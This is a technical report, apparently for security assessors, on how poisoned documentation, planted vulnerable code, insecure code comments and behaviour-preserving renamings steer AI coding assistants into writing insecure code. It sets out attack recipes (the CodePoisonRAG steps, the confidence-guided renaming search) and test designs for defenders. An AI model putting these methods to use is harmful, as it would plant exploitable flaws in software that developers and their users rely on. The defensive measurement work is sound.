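| Success with GPT-4o-mini | 11.5–67.7% | 10.0–63.3% | 4.5–10.3% |
| Success with GPT-4o | 0–46.7% | 10.0–67.3% | 1.3–11.9% |
| Success with DeepSeek-V3 | 0–53.3% | 10.0–65.3% | 0–10.3% |
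| Success with DeepSeek-R1 | 0–26.7% | 5.6–46.9% | 3.8–16.3% |
| Success with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0–33.3% | 50.0–95.9% | 5.1–14.3% |

The paper's summary gives success rates of over 50% for popular packages such as matplotlib. The rate for matplotlib was over 50% with GPT-4o-mini, but only 9.7% with GPT-4o and 3.2% with GPT-4 Turbo. The table summarizes 126 combinations of malicious name and model. The attack succeeded more than half the time in 12 of them and less than 10% of the time in 39.

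Misspelled names did worse than names that suggested a safer or newer version, probably because models correct the spelling. Some tests were very small. The rates for the Python package requests are all either zero or 12.5%, which suggests eight test questions and at most one success for each rate. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The number of places is more likely to still apply, because it doesn't depend on the model that writes the code.

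JavaScript had the most poisoned documents, but the attack's success rates were lowest there. Ye and colleagues suggest that JavaScript's flexible ways of importing packages made the attack harder. But poisoned documents took fewer than three of the ten places for JavaScript, so the attack was already doing badly at selection, before the model wrote any imports.

The success rate did not always rise with the number of places. When the researchers translated the test questions about pandas into French, the number of places fell from 6.87 to 4.88, but the success rate with DeepSeek-V3 rose from 16.3% to 32.6%.

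The poisoned shares look tiny because they count every document in the collection, including those on other subjects, which aren't real competition for the poisoned ones. In a separate test with matplotlib, the attack started to work once the attacker had poisoned 3% of the documents that mention the package, which was 0.01% of the collection. At that ratio, the 0.15% that the researchers poisoned by default would be about 45% of the documents that mention matplotlib, though this is only a rough estimate because the figures are rounded.

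It is also unclear whether the clean originals stayed in the collection. In the scenario, the attacker can only add documents, but Ye and colleagues describe the experiment as poisoning a share of the existing ones. If the poisoned versions replaced the originals, they faced less competition than a real attacker's documents would.

### When the victim uses a different retriever

In the main tests, the attacker tuned the documents on the same embedding model the victim used. Ye and colleagues then switched the victim to three other models. The last column gives results for documents without the ranking part, tested on the original model.

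| Package | Same model | all-mpnet-base-v2 | bge-base-en-v1.5 | e5-base-v2 | No ranking part, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 6.87 | 3.33 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 2.70 |
| scipy | 5.35 | 2.47 | 2.35 | 1.65 | 2.53 |
| sklearn | 7.39 | 3.45 | 2.61 | 2.97 | 3.03 |

The attack lost at least half its places in every case. In seven of the nine combinations, the tuned documents took fewer places than untuned ones took on the original model. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not test untuned documents on the other three models. Still, it suggests that when an attacker guesses the wrong model, much of the attack's remaining success comes from the documents' subject, and the tuned string adds little.

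Success rates with GPT-4o-mini fell too, though unevenly. For pandas, they went from 36.0% to 30.2%, 1.2% and 15.1% on the three other models.

The experiments did not include a reranker, which Ye and colleagues expect could weaken the attack further. They report that the attack also worked on Cursor and Copilot, but give no success rates.

### Attackers who know the requests and attackers who don't

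In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted vulnerable code without any tuning. They used 12,053 functions from real projects in C, C++, Java and Python, each in a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The repaired versions made up the knowledge base, and the attacker added vulnerable ones. Each request described one of the functions, often in text written by a language model, and the assistant received the single best match as an example.

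If the attacker knew a request, they planted the flawed functions closest to it in meaning. Otherwise, they grouped similar functions in the knowledge base and planted flawed code that resembled the most typical members of each group. In both cases, the attacker had no access to the victim's retriever, so they chose the code with their own embedding model.

| What the attacker knows | Functions planted | Flawed example retrieved, embeddings | Flawed example retrieved, BM25 |
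|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 1 for that request | 38% | 5% |
| The request | 9 for that request | 42% | 7% |
| Only the knowledge base | About 2,400 in total | 9% | 6% |
| Only the knowledge base | About 9,600 in total | 35% | 25% |
| Only the knowledge base | About 12,000 in total | 42% | 43% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that keeping requests secret makes poisoning much harder, since one planted function achieves about as much against a known request as 9,642 do against unknown ones. But the one function targets a single request, while the 9,642 cover all 12,053. Across all the requests, an attacker who knows them gets 0.38 successful retrievals per planted function, and an attacker who doesn't gets 0.44. Knowing the requests therefore let the attacker plant just one function for the request that mattered, but didn't make that function more effective.

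The second attacker also had some information about the test requests, because it could read the knowledge base and every request described a function already in it. Programmers often ask for code that doesn't exist yet, and those requests would be harder to predict from the existing code.

Even with nine planted functions for a known request, the embedding-based retriever chose a flawed one only 42% of the time. The likely reason, which Lin and colleagues don't give, is that the retriever can also choose the repaired version of each flawed function, which is almost identical. In a separate test, the retriever ranked the right function first for 79% of requests. If the flawed and repaired versions each rank first in about half of those cases, the flawed one ranks first for about 40% of requests, close to the measured rates.

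BM25 ranked the right function first for only 14% of these requests, and it also retrieved much less of the poisoned code. A better retriever also finds more of the planted code that matches a request, so a vendor that improves its search can cause more planted examples to be selected.

In the study's most quoted result, a single poisoned example raised the share of vulnerable code from CodeLlama, an open model for programming, from 29% to 48%. Another language model assessed whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with human reviewers in 72% to 84% of cases, depending on the programming language.

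At least one of the increases is too large to come from the poison alone. With BM25 and nine planted functions, the vulnerable share of Llama 3's code rose from 22% to 33%, although only 7% of its prompts contained a flawed example. The other four percentage points or so must have another cause, perhaps errors by the judge. The retrieval rates are more reliable because they don't depend on the judge.

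### Why relevant code ranks without tuning

Gadey and colleagues planted 85 code examples without access to the victim's system, and all 85 appeared in the top three results for their requests, even after reranking. The same selection condition explains both this result and the finding that untuned malicious text is never retrieved, although the two seem to conflict. An instruction to answer "Yes" has little in common with a question about finance, so it scores poorly unless the attacker adds text to it. A function that downloads a log file already matches a request for such a function, and removing a security check barely changes what the function is about.

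The high rate also depends on how closely the requests matched the planted code. Each of the 85 requests described the purpose of one planted function, so the attacker had in effect guessed the task correctly every time. The exact wording mattered little, since paraphrasing the requests lowered the average similarity only from 0.77 to 0.72 and all 85 functions stayed in the top three.

They then sent 50 programming requests from an outside benchmark, which involved the same types of weakness but not the planted tasks. Only eight of these (16%) brought a poisoned function into the top three. With so few requests, the true rate could be from about 8% to 29%. The knowledge base also held no unpoisoned code written for these 50 tasks, so a poisoned function probably didn't need a high score to reach the top three. In a project with plenty of relevant code, the rate might be lower.

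Both studies used the same embedding model and the same 12,053 repaired functions, so neither explains the gap between 85 out of 85 here and 38% in Lin and colleagues' test. The number of places in the prompt probably explains much of it. With three places, a planted function can rank below the repaired original and still reach the prompt, but with one place it can't. Gadey and colleagues also wrote each planted function to fit its task, while Lin and colleagues chose from existing flawed code.

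| Planted text | What the attacker has to guess | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic instruction (Chang and colleagues) | Nothing | Never in the top five |
| The same instruction with a tuned prefix | The question and the embedding model | Nearly always in the top five for most collections |
| Python documentation with a plain recommendation (Ye and colleagues) | The package | 1.4–3.0 of ten places |
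| Python documentation with the full method | The package, typical questions and the embedding model | 4.0–7.4 of ten places |
| Existing flawed code (Lin and colleagues) | The function | First place for 38% of requests with embeddings, 5% with BM25 |
| Flawed code written for the task (Gadey and colleagues) | The function | In the top three for 85 of 85 requests |
| The same code, unrelated requests | Nothing | In the top three for 8 of 50 requests |

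An attacker who can guess what programmers will ask for therefore has little need to tune the planted text. The tests of tuned text did not cover rerankers, but rerankers did not stop relevant planted code. There is little reason to expect them to, since their job is to find text that fits the request.

An agent that relies only on text search doesn't use vector similarity scores, so a prefix tuned to change a text's vector would be of little use. The search would probably find relevant code, because such code naturally contains the words an agent is likely to search for. None of these four studies tested this kind of search.

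### Running the test on a particular assistant

The assessor can measure selection with harmless text, since the question at this stage is only whether the text arrives. A test on an assistant with an index could go as follows:

1. Collect ordinary requests from the company's logs. Use some to design the planted items and keep the rest for the test.
2. Send the test requests before planting anything, and record s_k for each if the system shows its scores.
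3. Plant an off-topic note and some relevant code, each with a unique marker that does nothing.
4. Send the test requests again, with the same reranker and settings that programmers use, and look for the markers in the logged prompts.
5. Remove the planted items and refresh the index.

Suppose the clinic company runs this test on the internal search tool that retrieves examples from a public dataset. In this invented example, 12 of 100 test requests concern exporting appointments to a calendar. The assessor plants a harmless calendar function, which reaches the prompt for nine of those 12 requests and for one of the other 88. The selection rate is 75% for calendar requests, about 1% for the rest and 10% overall. The 75% describes the risk from an attacker who wants to change the calendar code, while the 10% describes how often this one item would appear in the company's ordinary work. Reporting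 only one of these two figures could make the same tool look very dangerous or nearly safe.

The off-topic note reaches the prompt for none of the 100 requests. This is encouraging, but a true rate of up to about 3% could produce no cases in a sample of this size. The test also doesn't measure whether tuned text would reach the prompt. If an attacker could identify the tool's embedding model, the assessor should repeat the test with a harmless note that begins with a copy of a likely request. If that note reaches the prompt, the tool is exposed. If it doesn't, the tool may still be exposed, because a tuned prefix is more effective than a copied request.

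The assessor can use the recorded values of s_k to decide which subjects to examine next. Low values indicate subjects on which the tool has little legitimate code to offer, so a planted example there would face the least competition.

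## Measuring whether selected text changes the code

Once a planted item is in the prompt, the assessor has to find out whether it changes the code the model writes. The item might contain an instruction, a flawed example for the model to copy, or a harmless-looking edit that shifts the output. Researchers have measured all three, but each study compares its results with a different baseline, and the choice of baseline matters as much as the success rate.

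### Instructions in comments

Programmers often leave comments in unfinished code describing what to write next, and an assistant is supposed to follow them. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested what happens when these comments describe insecure code. They wrote 700 unfinished functions for Flask, a Python framework for web applications. Each function received input from a web user, and its comment described an insecure way to use that input. The comments covered ten types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which a user's input becomes part of a database command.

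Ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters completed every function once. They also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. Five detectors then checked the code: a standard security scanner, a tool that traces user input, a set of known patterns, a search for exposed secrets and a small language model. An output counted as vulnerable if any detector found a weakness of at least medium severity, even if it was not the one requested in the comment.

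With the insecure comments, 77.4% to 92.3% of outputs were vulnerable, depending on the model, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for the ordinary tasks. Of the vulnerable outputs, 86.2% to 91.0% were rated high or critical. The pattern detector might have been biased towards the weaknesses that the researchers planted, so they repeated the count without it. The rate fell to between 62% and 79% for eight of the models and to about 50% for the other two, still far above the rate for ordinary tasks.

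These figures overstate what an outsider's comment could do, for two reasons. The first is that the user's request in the test told the model to complete every part marked by such a comment, in effect approving the comment in advance. In the attack the paper describes, the programmer makes a general request and the model picks up a stranger's comment along the way.

The other reason is that the two sets of tasks differ in more than the comment. Nearly all the Flask functions passed user input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little opportunity to write vulnerable code. Some comments also specified a function that is insecure by design, such as one that runs whatever system command a web user names. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the task. To separate them, a researcher would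 have to give the model the same function with a secure and an insecure comment, then check for the specific weakness, because a general detector could flag both versions for their surrounding code.

The study shows that small open models rarely refuse an insecure specification or repair it. Training a model to follow instructions did not cause this. In three pairs of models that differed only in this training, the trained version produced 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points fewer vulnerable outputs.

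The paper also includes one example from a newer and larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused a direct request for code that would let web users set their own administrator rights, but wrote it when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished function. The researchers present this as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens.

### Instructions, hints and examples on older models

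*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) compared several kinds of planted text on the same models. The researchers ran 2,800 trials on CodeT5+, CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, divided equally among four conditions. The prompt contained either nothing about security, a direct instruction to do something insecure, a hint that security did not matter (for instance because the code was only a prototype), or an example of vulnerable code. The table shows how often the models wrote vulnerable code.

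| Text in the prompt | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct instruction | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Hint | 20% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Vulnerable example | 20% | 20.4% | 75% | 10% |

The paper's figures do not fully agree. For example, another table puts GPT-4's average across the three attacks at 40%, but the figures above average 33%, so only the large differences are safe to use. The two GPT models wrote no vulnerable code from neutral prompts, yet they followed insecure instructions far more often than the two open models did. Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions made the GPT models more likely to follow insecure ones, but they did not test this. Their explanation fits poorly with the paired models in *Hidden in the Comments*, where such training slightly reduced the rate of vulnerable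 code.

GPT-4 also followed most of the instructions but copied few of the examples, so a model's resistance to one kind of planted text is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

The two studies disagree about whether the text's position matters. Del Orbe and colleagues found that planted text succeeded 62.1% of the time when it was 10 to 50 tokens before the code to be written, and 22.7% of the time when it was at least 300 tokens away. Munir and colleagues moved the comment to the top, middle and bottom of the file and found no clear difference, but they tested only 30 functions on each of two models. The files were also short, and the request told the model to look for the comment wherever it was.

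All four models in the June study are obsolete, so its success rates are weak evidence about current assistants. Its list of effective wordings may still help assessors write test documents. Text succeeded most often when it presented the insecure method as a requirement (58.3%) or justified it by compatibility with older software (51.7%), and both kinds of wording are common in real documentation.

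### Building a flawed example

In CodePoisonRAG, the attack that Gadey and colleagues developed, the attacker prepares each poisoned example in four steps:

1. Choose a task that programmers are likely to request, and find a secure function that performs it.
2. Choose a weakness that fits the task. A function that opens files suits path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the permitted folder.
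3. Follow the user's input through the function to the operation where it could do harm, and remove or weaken the protection on the way.
4. Add a comment that falsely says the protection is there.

In one of the paper's examples, a C function writes a user's message to a log. The secure version copies the message into a fixed-size space in memory and stops when the space is full. The flawed version uses a closely related command that doesn't stop, so a long message overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The function's name, purpose and nearly all of its code are the same in both versions.

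The researchers made 85 such items, each for a different task. They wrote the 65 Java items by hand and produced the 20 C items with the help of a language model. Three open models wrote code for the 85 matching requests. All 85 items had reached the prompt, so the success rates measure only the items' influence on the code.

The success rate was 0.93 for Code Llama 13B and 0.80 for both Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. The table gives the number of outputs with the chosen weakness. For the "secure example" column, the researchers replaced each flawed item with a secure counterpart. They ran this comparison only for Code Llama.

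| Weakness | Items | Code Llama, secure example | Code Llama, flawed example | Qwen, flawed example | DeepSeek, flawed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input used as a format string (C) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Buffer overflow (C) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading or writing outside a buffer (C) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Running user input as code (Java) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SQL injection (Java) | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
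| Unsafe deserialization (Java) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Requests to addresses a user chooses (Java) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Path traversal (Java) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Running user input as a system command (Java) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting (Java) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 85 | 25 | 79 | 68 | 68 |

Even with a secure example to copy, Code Llama wrote the target weakness for 25 of the 85 requests (29%). With a flawed example, it did so for 79 (93%). The effect was largest for weaknesses that Code Llama seldom produced otherwise, such as format strings, which rose from zero requests to ten. Cross-site scripting, in which a user's input runs as a script in someone else's browser, rose from six to ten.

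Attempts to make models write unsafe deserialization, which rebuilds program objects from untrusted data, succeeded for only five of ten requests on every model. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models often use a safer method instead.

The results for Qwen and DeepSeek have no "secure example" column, so it is unclear how much of their 0.80 comes from the attack. Qwen's six cases of cross-site scripting could be its normal rate. Even the Code Llama comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the security flaws. The researchers compared Qwen's outputs with both versions of the examples using CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two pieces of code from 0 to 1. The outputs scored 0.594 against the flawed examples and 0.169 against the secure originals. These scores would be close if the two versions differed by only a line or two, so many of the flawed functions probably differed from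 their originals in other ways too. If so, they may also have fitted the requests better, which could explain part of the gap between 25 and 79.

The flawed examples also influenced requests that the attacker had not planned for. Eight unrelated requests brought a flawed example into the prompt, and six of them (75%) led to vulnerable code. With only eight cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 93%, and there was no comparison run.

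### What the false safety comments added

Each comment was chosen to fit the item's weakness. For instance, an item open to path traversal came with a comment saying that the code validates all file paths. The comments were meant to make the model trust the example and to help the item match requests that mention security.

False assurances in the code comments made almost no difference on Code Llama. The attack succeeded for 77 of 85 requests without the comments and 79 with them, and both extra successes were SQL injections. Gadey and colleagues did not run this test on the other two models. False comments may also help at the ingestion stage by persuading a human reviewer to accept the item, but the experiment had no human reviewers.

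For a defender, this means that deleting comments from retrieved code would have prevented very few of the successes.

### How the study judged success

Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether each output contained the target weakness. It had to trace the user's input from where it enters the function to the operation where it does harm, and to answer "safe" if any step in that path was missing. Incomplete code and code in the wrong language counted as safe. Checks that only looked protective did not count as protection. If an output contained flawed code followed by a corrected version, the judge considered only the flawed version, on the assumption that a programmer would keep it.

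The rules are strict, but the result still depends on which model applies them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found the weakness in all 85 of Qwen's outputs, while GLM-5.1 found it in 68. The researchers preferred GLM-5.1 because it is the stronger model and gives the lower figure. That is reasonable, but the two models disagreed on 17 of 85 outputs, which is a large share, and the paper reports no check by human reviewers. The researchers also did not run the code, so some of the functions counted as successful might not work well enough for a programmer to accept them.

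### One renamed variable in Copilot

The XOXO attack uses edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. In the demonstration with the Django search page, the attacker removed one word from the name of a setting in the file that Copilot included in the prompt. Nothing else in the file changed, and the project worked as before.

With the setting's original name, Copilot wrote a search function that sent the user's search text to the database separately from the command, which is the safe way. With the shortened name, it pasted the text into the command, so anyone using the search page could have altered the command. Štorek and colleagues repeated the test in several sessions and got the flaw only with the renamed setting. The flaw also appeared when they moved the setting to another file and imported it.

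The researchers reported the problem to GitHub, and their later tests indicate that this attack no longer works, but other renamings might still work. The setting's new name was ordinary, so a filter that blocked it would also block legitimate code.

Reviewers could only catch the edit by asking how an assistant would react to the new name, which nobody can tell by reading.

### Searching for names that change the output

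The attacker in the demonstration found the name by experimenting. Štorek and colleagues automated this with a program that searches for harmful renamings. It uses the model's confidence in its own output, which it calculates from the probability p that the model gave each of the n tokens it wrote:

confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

If the model wrote three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is −0.34. If a renaming changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, it falls to −0.52. The output may still be the same at this point, but the model is closer to writing something else. The search has two phases:

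1. Try random renamings one at a time and record the confidence after each. Stop if one of them makes the model write faulty code.
2. If none does, combine the renamings, starting with those that lowered confidence most, and test the output after each addition.

The second phase relies on the researchers' finding that, in the open models they tested, two renamings that each lower confidence usually lower it further when combined. The program repeats both phases until it succeeds or reaches its query limit.

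The attacker can use only the first phase against services that do not reveal token probabilities, which included Anthropic's at the time. This worked nearly as well as using both phases. Adding the second raised the success rate for bugs by at most 8.8 percentage points.

### Results for bugs and vulnerabilities

To test the search, Štorek and colleagues gave eight models short Python tasks. Each prompt contained the task and three randomly chosen solved tasks from the same collection, in which the program had changed names. Because the altered code was already in the prompt, the results measure its influence on the models' output but not whether an assistant would have selected it.

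The study counted an attack only if the model had solved the task correctly without the attack. For bugs, an attack succeeded if the new code failed at least one test. For vulnerabilities, the new code had to pass every functional test and fail at least one security test. The vulnerability standard is stricter than the one in the other studies, because the flawed code has to work.

| | HumanEval+ (bugs) | MBPP+ (bugs) | CWEval (vulnerabilities) | Average queries per attack on CWEval |
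|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Six open models, best method for each | 50.6–97.1% | 75.4–99.9% | 27.7–66.7% | 2,927–5,839 |

The paper's averages are 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities. They include results from both versions of the search, so each open model counts twice and each of the two commercial models counts once. Counting each model once, with its better result, would change the averages by less than a percentage point.

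The small number of tasks behind the vulnerability results is a bigger problem. The percentages are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, of which each model solved 9 to 13 securely before the attack. Claude's 40% would therefore be four tasks out of ten, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

The bug results are based on hundreds of tasks, but some of the bugs are debatable. The paper's example of a subtle bug is a function Claude wrote to calculate the derivative of a polynomial. For a constant, it returns a list containing a zero, which fails the test. Zero is the correct derivative of a constant, so the code seems to have failed only because the test required an empty list.

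When the attack produced a vulnerability, the model had usually left out a protection. In one case, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that redirects users only to addresses within a given domain. Its original code accepted the domain itself or anything that ended with a dot followed by the domain. After the attacker renamed a parameter in an unrelated function, the new code no longer required the dot. Anyone could then register a longer domain name with the same ending and have users redirected to it.

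### What a success rate means after thousands of attempts

An attack in this study succeeds if any one of thousands of renamings works, so the 52.26% is the share of tasks for which the search found a harmful renaming. It is weak evidence of the effect of a typical renaming. If only one renaming in 5,000 makes a model drop a security check, a search that tries 5,000 random renamings has a 63% chance of finding one, but a programmer who renames a variable for ordinary reasons has a 0.02% chance of causing the same flaw.

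Bugs were much easier to produce. The search needed about 22 queries on average for Llama 3.1 8B on the MBPP+ tasks. If a few dozen random renamings are enough to break the model's answer, colleagues' ordinary edits probably break it sometimes too.

The same arithmetic weakens another of the paper's findings. Štorek and colleagues report that the attack worked far better when they raised the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, from 0 to 1. On HumanEval+, the success rate for the most resistant open model rose from 50.6% to 99.6%, with an average of 70 queries. But at that temperature a model sometimes makes mistakes without any attack. If it fails a task in 2% of attempts, it has a 76% chance of failing at least once in 70 attempts. Showing how much the renaming contributed would require running the unaltered prompt 70 times as well.

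The attacker makes the queries in private, on their own account, before touching the project, which makes them less of an obstacle. Reproducing the victim's prompt is harder. The search finds a name that works with one exact prompt, and a change to another file in that prompt might undo the effect. The Copilot attack still worked after one such change, but the researchers do not claim that this always happens.

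The test prompt may also have helped the attack, because it told the models to follow the naming style of the solved tasks and reuse their functions where possible. But the solved tasks had little to do with the target task, and an attacker might have more influence when an assistant selects related code.

Many of the new names would also look strange to a reviewer. In one successful attack, a function that writes a welcome message received a name about configured targets. The researchers describe the altered code as natural because it scores above 96 out of 100 for similarity to the original in nearly all cases, but the score measures how little of the code changed, not whether the new name makes sense. The Copilot case is more worrying for a team that reviews its code because the new name there is ordinary.

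### Injection tests on current models

The newest model with published rates in these experiments is Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model from February 2026. For the large commercial models that most assistants use, the main evidence comes from the model makers' safety reports, called system cards, which include tests of indirect prompt injection against the model working as an agent.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
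|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A constrained coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model's responses | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | The same adaptive coding test | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Instructions in emails, web pages, code repositories and other tool results | 3.77% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Anthropic's card. OpenAI's figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and is an average over several kinds of work, including coding. The tests differ too much to rank the companies. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than the older Opus 4.6, most likely because it faced a harder test.

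It also matters whether a rate refers to single attempts or to whole scenarios. The test of Fable 5 allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the attacker would almost always fail. Digital Applied's summary fits either reading, so an assessor should take the definition from the card.

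Attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. When Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Attempts evidently always failed in some scenarios and soon succeeded in others. The coding result was 0%, compared with 78.6% for the interface, so a rate for one kind of work should not be used for another.

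None of these rates applies to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the Fable 5.2 card, which include a section on prompt injection in agents. An assessor whose product uses that model should start there. For the other two, the assessor needs a rate for the exact model and for coding, either from the maker or from their own test. Independent figures exist for some models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

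All of these tests measure resistance to hidden instructions. A model could score 0% on them and still copy a flawed example, because programmers want it to copy relevant code. The tests also don't cover harmless-looking renamings. There are no published rates for either kind of influence on the models in the table. The best evidence available is the high rates on small or older models, which may not apply to the models in the table.

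Current models still write insecure code without any attacker. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports scores for security and working code, in that order. Endor Labs, which sells security software, ran the test itself. The result does not show that Fable 5.2 would copy a planted flaw, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model that often misses security problems on its own to notice one in an example.

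### Running the comparison on a particular assistant

An assessor can measure influence with the requests that brought a planted item into the prompt in the selection test. At the clinic company, a harmless calendar function reached the prompt for nine of 12 calendar requests. The assessor now works in an isolated copy of the system, so that no programmer receives flawed code, and prepares a version of the function that fails to check whether the user may see the appointments. The test then has five steps:

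1. Run each of the nine requests ten times with the flawed function in the prompt.
2. Repeat the runs with a secure version of the function in the same place.
3. Repeat them again with no calendar function.
4. Keep the model, its settings and everything else in the prompt the same throughout.
5. Test whether each output works and whether it contains the missing check. A person who doesn't know which version was in the prompt should review any unclear cases.

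These are invented results:

| Calendar function in the prompt | Working outputs without the check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| None | 27 of 90 | 30% |
| Secure | 9 of 90 | 10% |

The effect of the flaw depends on what the planted function replaces. The attacker raises the rate from 30% to 60% if the company has no calendar code, but from 10% to 60% if the planted function displaces a secure one. CodePoisonRAG measures the second case, so its result would overstate the effect in a knowledge base with nothing relevant in it.

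The assessor can multiply this effect by the selection rate of 75%. If there was no calendar code before, the planted function adds 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, or about 23 flawed outputs per 100 calendar requests. If it displaces secure code every time, it adds 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375, or about 38. Ten runs of the same request tend to give similar results, so the 90 outputs provide less information than 90 separate requests would. The assessor should therefore also report how many of the nine requests showed an effect.

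To test whether the model follows instructions in the files, the assessor can use the same design with a harmless action, such as adding a particular comment to the code. The request should be ordinary and not mention these instructions. If it tells the model to follow them, the test will repeat the main weakness of *Hidden in the Comments*.

Few assessors will want to run thousands of queries to find a harmful renaming. They can instead make 20 or 30 sensible renamings in a file that the assistant always reads, and count how often a security check disappears from the output. They should also test the unaltered file the same number of times, because the check may sometimes disappear there too. If it disappears more often with the renamings than without them, the assistant's secure answers are fragile, and an attacker who searches for a harmful name is likely to find one.

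## Working out what a larger context window changes

A larger context window has no effect until the assistant uses it. Anthropic's newest Claude models accept one million tokens, about 60 to 120 times what the completion models in JetBrains' 2025 competition could accept, but an assistant with a token budget of 8,000 sends the same prompt to all of them. The prompt changes when the vendor raises the budget or k, or lets an agent read more files before it stops. Assessors' measurements of selection and influence hold only for the settings they tested.

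A larger context window can both help and hinder an attacker. Retrieving more items (a higher k) lowers the score a planted item needs to be included, so it appears in the prompt more often. But the item then makes up less of the prompt and sits beside more legitimate items, some of which may contradict it. The prompt's length and the item's position may also affect what the model uses. If the whole repository fits in the window, the planted item doesn't need to outrank others to be included.

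### One planted item and ten

In this invented example, the attacker plants either one item or ten similar ones. All items are the same length, and every request is about the subject of the planted items.

| k | One planted: chance it is present | One planted: share of the selected items when present | Ten planted: chance that any is present | Ten planted: average number when any is present | Ten planted: share of the selected items |
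|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | 60% | 5% | 80% | 7 | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 95% | 9 | 9% |

Between k = 5 and k = 100, the single item's chance of being present triples, while its share falls to a twentieth. Suppose it changes the code in 60% of cases when k is 5. Its overall success rate is then 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. At k = 100, it only has to change the code in more than 20% of cases for the attacker to do better than before. In general, raising k from k₁ to k₂ helps the attacker if

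I(k₂) / I(k₁) > P(k₁) / P(k₂)

where P is the chance that the item is present and I is the influence rate once it is. An item that was already present every time can't gain anything. The 85 flawed functions that Gadey and colleagues planted all reached the top three, so a higher k could only have diluted them.

An attacker can keep up their share of a larger prompt by planting more items, but the number of items limits that share. Ten items can fill at most a tenth of 100 places, and an attacker who wants 60% of the places must get 60 items into the prompt. A high k therefore makes it easier to get an item into the prompt but harder to fill most of it.

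### How presence and share change with k

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of a question-answering system. A planted passage was about 4 percentage points more likely to be retrieved when the system returned three passages (k = 3) instead of two, and 9 points more likely when it returned five. The choice of retriever had a larger effect. A retriever that followed links between documents was 17 points less likely than BM25 to return the planted passage. The planted passages opened with the user's question so that they would rank high at any k. Text that ranks lower would probably gain more from a larger k. Pereira and colleagues name the model and the make-up of the knowledge base, not k, as the major influences on whether the attack finally succeeds.

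There are also figures for code. Ye and colleagues ran their attack on Python packages with k set to 5, 10 and 20, and counted the poisoned documents among the results. As shares, the counts come to:

| Package | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| pandas | 67% | 69% | 67% |
| scipy | 59% | 54% | 46% |
| requests | 65% | 53% | 44% |
| numpy | 49% | 48% | 44% |
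| collections | 39% | 40% | 36% |
| Average of all 12 malicious names | 60% | 60% | 57% |

For matplotlib, the share stayed near three quarters. The attacker had poisoned perhaps 45% of the documents that mention the package, so another poisoned document was nearly always available to fill the next place. For requests and scipy, the poisoned documents seem to have run short, and the share fell by a third for requests and a fifth for scipy. The share would fall much more steeply for an attacker who can plant only two or three documents, as in the invented example.

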